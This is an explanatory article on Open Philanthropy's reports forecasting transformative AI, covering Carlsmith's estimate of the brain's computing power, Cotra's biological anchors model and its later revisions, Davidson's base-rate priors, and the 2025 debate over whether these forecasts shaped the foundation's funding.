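# Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations reports on AI timelines and economic growth

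## The purpose of the reports and the estimate of the brain's computing power

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-making foundation, published a series of long reports on when and how fast artificial intelligence (AI) might transform the world. Most of the reports came out of a project called Worldview Investigations. The researchers drew on neuroscience, economic history and the falling price of computing, and stated their conclusions as probabilities.

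Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later Open Philanthropy, where he oversaw the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, saying the new name better described a funder and adviser that works with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

A foundation that expects transformative AI in fifteen years has reason to spend its money differently from one that expects it in eighty. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy thought the arrival of such AI likely enough to drive many of its decisions, and that "it felt very unhealthy to be making that bet" without examining it. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) gave the same reason in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, where he called the date of advanced AI "decision-relevant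 for our grant-making".

In these reports, transformative AI means AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best-known report in the series, defined the term by economic growth. Transformative AI would raise the growth of world output tenfold, from about 2 to 3% a year to 20 to 30%, if people used it wherever that was profitable. At 20% a year, the world economy doubles in under four years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. The median of a forecast is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened.

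Much of the argument depends on amounts of computation, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model. It can be far larger than the number needed to run the model once. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as many.

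Carlsmith, Cotra and Tom Davidson wrote as members of the foundation's research staff, and David Roodman, an economist, wrote as a senior adviser. They sent drafts to outside readers. For the brain report, Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and published notes of the conversations with their approval. Seven named readers then commented on early drafts or parts of them, and six unnamed neuroscientists read a later one. Carlsmith did not try to consult a representative group of experts, and he warned that those willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

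| Author | Date | Question | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | June 2020 | What does the long history of world output imply about future growth? | The fitted model's output runs to infinity, at the median, in 2047 |
| Carlsmith | September 2020 | How much computing power is enough to match the human brain? | More likely than not, 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Cotra | 2020 (draft) | When will someone be able to afford to train transformative AI? | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, almost 80% by 2100 |
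| Davidson | March 2021 | What would base rates alone suggest about the date of AGI? | About 8% by 2036 |
| Davidson | June 2021 | Could AI bring growth above 30% a year? | Plausible this century |
| Davidson | 2023 | How long from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them? | About three years, at the median |

### The dispute over funding

Cotra described her 169-page draft as informal. Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* that a document "likely to affect millions of dollars in funding" was still kind of formal. In December 2025, people argued publicly and at length about whether the forecasts had affected the funding.

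Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had sought Open Philanthropy's money, and he had rejected Cotra's method in print years before. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), posted on two forums, he wrote that two beliefs had controlled the foundation's funding before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They were that AGI was thirty or more years away at the median and that the chance of "utter AI ruin" was below 10%. He cited Cotra's report and a separate report by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, which put the risk at about 5%, as examples. He recalled staff telling him in person that these represented the outlook MIRI would have to address if it wanted a grant.

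Yudkowsky invited others to contradict him with evidence that people who expected AGI sooner, or thought a good outcome less likely, had controlled substantial sums, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count tolerance of dissent inside the office or a public concession that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

The fullest replies appeared in the LessWrong copy of the thread. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the whole organisation around 2020, a median AI timeline of thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin would be about right, although only Cotra's report gave that median. Davidson's base-rate report implied a later date, and his 2023 report an earlier one. Shah thought the foundation published to advance discussion. He also thought its beliefs had made little difference to grants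 for technical research, because almost everyone prefers to act on the scenarios in which AI comes soon, where they can have more influence. When he worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, he once asked a member of the foundation's staff for their view on a question. The person declined, fearing that grantees would change their opinions to match the funder's.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, went further. He thought most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than the figures Yudkowsky quoted. He pointed to a 2016 post in which Karnofsky put the chance of AGI by 2036 above 10% and said this belief was important to how highly he prioritized the subject. Karnofsky wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time on what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years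 left. He had thought a 10 to 50% chance by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. He conceded that his dates may have been bad, since he now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky had also extended the charge to "Oxford EAs", the effective altruists around the university. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote there that in 2017 he had asked eight people from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, including himself, to draw their probability curves for AGI, and the middle of their medians was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered people close to Open Philanthropy as generally expecting AI sooner than Cotra did in her report. Owen Cotton-Barratt had read the reports as "earnest attempts" to work out what was true and to let others engage with the reasoning. Yudkowsky answered that he did not doubt the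 earnestness, but that the foundation had not recognised how hard it is to keep the wish to please funders and friends from influencing one's beliefs about AI.

Most of this is testimony from people who worked for the foundation, took its money or knew its staff, and none of them went through the grants one by one. The 2016 post is better evidence, since Karnofsky wrote it long before anyone had a reputation to defend on this question. It shows that a modest probability of early AGI changed the foundation's priorities. But it is close to the kind of concession Yudkowsky had ruled out in advance, so it was unlikely to persuade him. The claim that the foundation held back short timelines until they were respectable looks weaker. Davidson's 2023 report came out two months after ChatGPT, but a contributor to the thread who had helped build the report's model said that the model and the basic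 argument existed by December 2021. Shah added that these investigations usually took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review.

The remaining disagreement is about incentives. Yudkowsky held that if a funder tells researchers that AI is probably decades away, but that it will pay for some papers just in case, the resulting papers do net harm, partly because researchers know who pays them. He suspected that professional forecasters had been influenced in the same way. One commenter replied that, if so, the influence had pushed their forecasts in the wrong direction. In 2022 a panel of forecasters with strong track records expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, when Cotra had already forecast a $1 billion run for 2025. Yudkowsky conceded that this should change his view somewhat.

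### How much computing power is enough

The forecasts start with an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had earlier tried to predict AI by asking when computers would equal it. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, took up the question after Dario Amodei suggested some arguments about it. Amodei was then a technical adviser to the foundation and later co-founded Anthropic. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the task to planning a brick bridge when only one old bridge exists to study. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but the minimum could be far lower. Carlsmith likewise looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough, given the right software, for any cognitive task the brain performs.

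He puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which amounts to counting operations at the brain's connections. Neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses, or spikes, that cross junctions called synapses. If a process inside a cell matters to thinking, Carlsmith reasons, it must affect the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces the signals can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The estimate then needs only three inputs:

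- the brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses;
- each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses every second;
- a model needs about 1 to 100 FLOP to capture the effect of each of them.

Multiplying the low values gives 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17. One FLOP per spike is enough for simple models of a synapse, and the factor of 100 allows for complications. Since the brain has about 10^11 neurons, the same range also allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. The top of that range is enough for a fairly detailed electrical model of the cell, more detailed than Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think necessary.

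The calculation is simple, but it leaves out processes that might require more computation. One is learning, which alters synapses. Carlsmith calls the computation needed for learning a significant source of uncertainty, although he thinks it probably fits within the range because many of the processes involved are slow. The brain also signals in other ways, including through diffuse chemicals, local electric fields and cells that are not neurons. He judges these too slow, too imprecise or too rare to add much to the total. A critic could reply that biology has often turned out to be more complicated than expected. One group trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron in detail, and scaling that network up to the whole brain could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s. On the other hand, neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modeling every one may be unnecessary, and evolution could not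 redesign the brain from scratch to make it efficient. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

The functional method estimates the brain's computing power by taking a part whose job a computer can already do, measuring how much computation the computer uses, and scaling up. This avoids the question of which details matter. Moravec had estimated that the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so his figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does much more. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales to between 10^16 and 10^20. The retina is also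 unrepresentative of the brain because it is more specialised and less able to change with experience.

Carlsmith also makes an estimate from the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier uses 10^10 FLOP/s to handle ten pictures a second, which is about the human rate. He assumes that a classifier as good as the brain would need a hundred times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. This is within the range of the synapse estimate, but the agreement is weak support because Carlsmith describes his values for both assumptions as "very made-up".

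The limit method uses physics to estimate a ceiling on the brain's computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ideal computer that erased one bit per FLOP could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on the same power, and one that erased eight bits per FLOP could do about 10^21. The method needs no theory of how neurons compute. However, the brain may not perform anything like a FLOP, and in theory a machine can carry out complicated computations while erasing very few bits. To get a true upper bound, one must also assume that the brain erases many bits for each FLOP needed to imitate it. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident of this, but others were not, and he does not consider the argument conclusive.

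The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information, assuming that a well-designed system balances communication with processing. The research group AI Impacts counted each spike through a synapse as a step across a network, compared the total with the performance of eight leading supercomputers and arrived at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, another of the foundation's technical advisers, made a rough comparison with a single graphics processor that would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith vetted neither estimate, and because they differ by at least a factor of 100, there is little reason to rely on the method yet.

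Overall, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%. The millionfold gap between these figures shows how uncertain the science is.

Processors have become faster since 2020, when Nvidia's $10,000 V100 performed up to about 10^14 FLOP/s and the billion-dollar Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10^17. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, reaches about 10^15 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, and Nvidia's later Blackwell chips more than double that. One processor can therefore match Carlsmith's central figure in operations per second, but it may still lack the memory, or the speed of access to memory, that a brain-sized model would need. One researcher whom Carlsmith cites could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths in his brain simulation and had to regenerate them at every step.

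Carlsmith warned that even a correct estimate would not mean that AI as capable as a brain was close, because the software would still have to be developed. Machine learning produces software through training, which requires running a system an enormous number of times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games of Go against itself. The computing power needed for one run therefore affects how much is needed to train the program. The foundation wanted Carlsmith's estimate more to understand these training requirements than to compare brains with chips.

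## From computing power to a date: the biological anchors forecast

The best-known forecast in the series starts from Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI), Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, a single AI system whose copies would together transform the world. She estimated how much compute training such a model would take with 2020 methods. She then projected how much compute a developer could afford in each later year and how far better methods would reduce the requirement. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could afford the required compute.

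Cotra thought transformative AI might well come from many interacting systems rather than one giant training run. She still estimated the cost of a single run to get a rough upper bound on how long transformative AI would take to arrive.

### The six anchors

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that stands in for the unknown training compute. Cotra used six because it is unclear which biological process corresponds to training a neural network.

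The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP, about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. Cotra multiplied this figure by a thousand, partly because neural networks learn from far more data than people do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, was trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of text. She still thought the result was too low, because it implied a large probability that a company could already have trained transformative AI by spending between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. She therefore gave less probability to amounts of computation that developers could already afford, which raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

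The three neural-network anchors start from the size of the trained model. Cotra assumed that it would perform about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain, because human designs are often less efficient than natural ones. A subjective second is the time in which a model takes in as much as a person does in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. In networks built like those of 2020, that much computation goes with about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The training compute is then

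training FLOP = F × H × N

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and N is the number of training examples. From the behaviour of existing networks, Cotra estimated N at roughly 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. Here that comes to about 6.5 × 10^14 examples.

The effective horizon length is how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. It is about one word for next-word prediction and might be years for running a company. With a horizon of one year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, the formula gives 10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. A horizon of half a minute would make the total a million times smaller.

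Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected animals for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so each training example might have to last as long. But shorter examples might be enough, because human trainers can reward steps that tend to pay off later, long chains of reasoning can be split into short steps, and habits learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game takes about twenty. Cotra therefore divided the possibilities into short horizons (up to 17 minutes), medium ones (up to about a week and a half) and long ones (up to 32 years).

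The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but sets the number of parameters to match the 750 million bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might find a way to do something similar. Cotra doubted that they could do it soon. If this anchor were right, training a model to learn new video games as fast as people do should have cost a little over $2 million, yet nobody had done it.

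The last anchor is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm, running at 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 individuals were alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
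| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgements. For the final 10%, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### When a developer could afford it

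In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. At that price the medium-horizon model would have cost 3 × 10^17 dollars, thousands of times the world's yearly output. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly the cost falls and the budget grows. A guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sets out Cotra's assumptions:

- the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold fall;
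- spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy;
- better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

If spending started at $1 billion in 2025 and doubled every two years, it would exceed $100 billion by 2040. For comparison, Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors* that the United States spent about 0.5% of its output on the Manhattan Project at the project's peak.

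The model gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050, and her own probability by 2036 was about 15%. She thought the model probably overstated the chance of very early dates, since it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance of later ones, since researchers would have decades to find other routes. When she released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the estimates were "very much in flux".

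A simplified version of the model reproduces the central result. Suppose the largest training run of 2020 was 12 orders of magnitude too small, which is about the gap between AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra's assumptions imply that effective compute grows about 2.4-fold a year, the product of roughly 1.4-fold growth from spending, 1.3-fold from falling prices and 1.3-fold from better algorithms. At that rate, the gap closes after about 32 years, in 2052. The full model adds a burst of spending before 2025 and ceilings later on.

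### Comparing the forecast with the data

Alexander checked the forecast in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years, which John Crox had assembled for a re-run of Davidson's later model. By these figures, the physical computation in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic progress adds another threefold, so effective compute grows 10.7-fold. (Alexander's text gives 3.6-fold as the old forecast of total growth, but Cotra's factors multiply to 2.4.)

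The simplified example shows how much each correction matters:

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4-fold | 32 | 2052 |
| Corrected for physical compute only | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Corrected for algorithms only | 5.5-fold | 16 | 2036 |
| Corrected for both | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Alexander attributes most of the forecast's error to algorithmic progress. He considers Cotra's figures for spending and prices close, but notes that she didn't account for training runs getting longer. In the table, however, correcting physical compute alone moves the date nearly as far as correcting algorithmic progress. Part of the gap in physical compute comes from comparing different periods. Cotra's 1.4-fold growth in spending applied only after 2025, and before then she expected the cost of the largest training run to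 rise roughly fourfold a year. If the projections hold, her mistake on physical compute was to expect the spending boom to slow.

Her figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from one study. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI measured how much computation image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold progress a year. Alexander writes that later research found the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, unlike work on the most capable models.

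The study had already lowered the estimate, and Cotra lowered it further, to about 1.3-fold. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on an image benchmark but not on a transformative task that no model has yet performed. At the time, Hernandez and Brown thought it unclear whether their trend applied to other tasks, and Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. By 2022 a reader had pointed out that the same study found faster progress in some language and game-playing systems.

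The threefold rate may depend on continued spending, however. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and only brought benefits at that scale. If so, slower growth in computing would also slow algorithmic progress, and multiplying the two as independent factors would overstate how quickly the gap closes.

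Alexander had tested the model's sensitivity in 2022 and found it reassuringly stable. He changed the anchor weights, cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of output, lowered economic growth, made prices fall more slowly and made algorithms improve faster. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But the faster algorithmic progress offset the slower price declines, so the test could not show how much either one mattered alone. Alexander recounts that Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research identified the underlying weakness, which was that Cotra had entered the rates for prices and algorithms as single values instead of ranges. This made the model overconfident.

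### Whether the anchors mean anything

Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that evolution and AI laboratories design things so differently that the computation used by one is almost useless for estimating how much the other will need. This objection would apply even if every growth rate had been right. Alexander illustrated it with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and predicts spaceflight for the year when ships grow as large as the moon.

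Yudkowsky also thought that a smooth rate of algorithmic progress could not represent the invention of a new approach. He argued that if methods had only become 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, researchers should be able to reproduce the achievements of 2021 with the old methods and 50 times the computing power. If the current approach was going to take until the 2050s, he expected people to find a new one well before then.

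Karnofsky conceded much of this. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force method whose cost Cotra had estimated, and that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. He valued the report because it showed that by 2060 developers would be able to afford even some absurdly large training runs, and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He therefore put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He put the chance by 2036 at no less than 10%, and had little sympathy for estimates above 50% for that date.

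This defence is stronger against late dates than early ones. An estimate of how much computation would be enough is a reason to be surprised if AI takes much longer, but a much weaker reason to rule out AI that needs far less computation. Karnofsky himself has since come to expect transformative AI much sooner.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that the elaborate model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually be able to afford even a re-run of evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model was still useful because it turned this one into a date. He credits nostalgebraist's broader point, since a few loosely estimated growth rates did determine the answer. Nostalgebraist had also mentioned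 in passing that the evidence on algorithms was thin.

Alexander also thought that progress since 2020 counted against Yudkowsky's argument about new approaches, because it had come mostly from scaling up existing methods. A writer on LessWrong disagreed, arguing that much of the recent progress came from reasoning models, which do more computation while answering a question. The writer argued that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last. A commenter replied that reasoning models had gained about two years of progress, but that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring people. Reasoning models count against a forecast based on training compute alone, although they still depend on the large trained networks that Cotra had in mind.

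The same writer objected to averaging the anchors. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. The writer compared this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a chance of the Second Coming at one end and of alien technology at the other. Even if the extremes cancel, a prime minister would have reason to distrust the middle of the forecast. Roodman had raised a related concern in April 2020, when his main criticism of a draft, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was its "ecumenical" approach. Cancellation limits how much the strangest anchors affect the median, but it doesn't show that the medium-horizon anchor is right.

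Epoch AI later built a similar model that used scaling laws instead of biology to estimate the required compute. Scaling laws describe the measured relationship between a network's training compute and its performance. The model also used newer data, and its median forecast was 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

### Cotra's revisions

Cotra moved her own median for transformative AI to 2040 within two years. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The most important reason was that she had previously pictured a model that could do nearly all scientific work, but now thought it would be enough to automate most of the tasks in AI research, after which better AI could take over the rest of science. Such a model could be smaller and could learn from short programming tasks, so it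 might not need the human-like efficiency at learning new skills that had led her to favor long horizons. Progress on some benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters expected.

Some evidence pointed the other way. Companies had made less commercial use of language models than Cotra expected. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had also found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, faster than the 0.8 power in her formula. Because she fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain, this raised her estimate of the compute required. A reader of the update found that odd, since the study had shown developers how to get better results from the same compute. The criticism of her method is fair, because developers can build a smaller model and train it on more data.

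By 2026 Cotra was working at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and forecasting its task time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon measures what a finished model can do, whereas the effective horizon length is how long its trainers must wait for useful feedback. Alexander confuses the two when he treats models' success on tasks longer than a few seconds as evidence against the short-horizon anchor. As Cotra had pointed out in 2020, a model trained on short examples may still be able to finish long tasks.

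In January 2026 the best time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In March she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her January forecasts for software were much too conservative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least once. She now guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

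The length of the tasks that models could complete was already difficult to measure. The best models could do nearly everything in METR's test, which had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. Estimates for the newest models were therefore much noisier than in 2025. Cotra also wondered whether the measure would still be meaningful for work lasting several weeks. People can divide a month-long software project among themselves, which is nearly impossible with a one-hour task, so a model that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on much larger projects.

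## Forecasts from base rates and from the history of economic growth

Cotra's forecast depends on a series of judgements about neural networks, and a few mistaken growth rates were enough to move her date by decades. That is a reason to want a second estimate that doesn't depend on how AI works. Psychologists call this approach taking the outside view. Someone planning a project takes the outside view when they ask how long similar projects took, instead of adding up the time each step should take. Davidson applied the outside view to AI research as a field, and Roodman applied it to the world economy.

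### AI research as a series of trials

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what probability someone should give to AGI by 2036 if they had been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began at Dartmouth. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field has used, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about how AI systems work or what they can do. AGI counts only if it costs no more than paying people to do the same work. The answer is a prior, a starting probability to adjust as other evidence comes in.

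Laplace's rule of succession is a natural first attempt. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was initially equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AI, each year without AGI takes the place of a sunrise. After 64 such years, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance over the next sixteen.

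But the rule gives odd answers for a new field. Before the first trial it puts the chance of success at one half, so with one-year trials, an observer in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, rising to 99% with one-month trials and falling to 83% with two-year trials. Ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year, and because the rule's initial estimates are too high, its estimate for 2036 will be too high as well.

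Davidson therefore used a more general rule, which requires four choices:

- what counts as a trial, such as a calendar year or a fixed percentage increase in research effort;
- the start date, after which failures count as evidence;
- the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success on the first trial;
- the weight of that starting guess, which determines how quickly failures reduce it.

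With the weight Davidson preferred, a trial that follows n failures succeeds with probability 1/(1/p + n), where p is the first-trial probability. Laplace's rule is the special case in which p is one half.

Davidson's central value of p for a calendar year is 1/300. After 65 failed years from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/(300 + 65), or 1/365. If that year fails too, the chance in 2022 is 1/366, and so on down to 1/380 in 2036. The chance that all sixteen years fail is 364/365 × 365/366 × … × 379/380, which simplifies to 364/380. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/380, or about 4%.

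The 65 failures make little difference to this result. Without them, the same starting guess would give 16/315, or about 5%. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 50% chance of success within 299 years, so 65 years without success is not very surprising. Davidson concludes that past failure is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of imminent AGI, but can't by itself justify a probability much below 5%. Anyone who gives a lower figure must think that, even in 1956, people should have expected AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years.

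Changing the start date or the weight has little effect on the result. Starting the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the result from 4.2% to 4.8%. Halving the weight lowers it to 3.6%.

### Counting researchers and computing power

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort in a fast-growing field, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He assumed that his calendar-year estimate already allowed for growth of 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. AI had grown faster, with the number of peer-reviewed papers rising by about 11% a year for two decades. At that rate, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 past years then count as about 160 trials, and the next 16 as about 40.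 The probability by 2036 becomes roughly 40/(300 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. To convert between research and compute, Davidson used the Hernandez and Brown study that Cotra had used for algorithmic progress. Over the seven years it covered, total researcher-years in AI roughly doubled, while the compute needed for a fixed result halved more than five times, so he counted one doubling of research as about five doublings of compute. This gave a probability of about 10% by 2036, and allowing for a later start date raised it to 15%.

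| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

To combine these, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of the versions under which AGI by 2020 had been most likely. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18%, and a 20% probability by 2100.

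Training compute has grown faster than Davidson assumed. In his central case, a training run in 2036 would cost $1 billion and, at the prices he expected, use about 20,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's figures, developers would reach that amount of compute around 2028. The compute trials that Davidson spread over sixteen years would then take about eight.

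Davidson calculated that his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025, and nobody had. Someone who relied on the method alone would therefore have become more doubtful about AGI while AI improved enormously. Davidson listed among the method's weaknesses that it does not account for such progress, which is a good reason to treat 8% as a starting point and not as a forecast to act on.

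### Whether the starting guess is arbitrary

Critics can object that the answer mostly restates the first-trial probability, which Davidson chose himself. With calendar-year trials, a value of 1/50 gives 12% by 2036, 1/100 gives 9%, 1/1,000 gives 1.5% and 1/3,000 gives 0.5%. He agreed that this was the most important input and a highly subjective one. His defence was that reference classes, or groups of comparable cases, limit the reasonable values. He used four:

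- **Goals that a serious scientific field is trying to reach.** Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because such a list leaves out failures, his cautious estimate was a 25% chance of success within a century, which gives 1/300. He considered this class the most relevant.
- **Other transformative technologies under development.** If each had a high chance of success, the world should expect several within a decade. This suggests a value below 1/100.
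- **Inventions that transformed work and society.** Counting two in all of history, and giving more weight to years of rapid technological progress, suggests a value below 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** AI Impacts found that an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. The data were the best of the four, but Davidson thought the comparison the least informative.

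He called all of these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could choose a value three times higher or lower than his. The arguments are most useful against very low values, since anyone who prefers 1/3,000 has to explain why a well-funded field has only a 3% chance of reaching its central aim in a century. But the reference classes give little help in choosing between 1/300 and 1/100, and the higher value doubles the probability by 2036.

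Treating research as a series of identical trials is also unrealistic, since it makes the first year the most likely one for success. AGI presumably needs several breakthroughs, so Davidson tested versions with several independent requirements, keeping the chance of success in the first century the same. Success became less likely in the early decades and more likely later, so the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two requirements and 6.9% with a hundred. These versions include no assumption about how many of the requirements researchers have already met.

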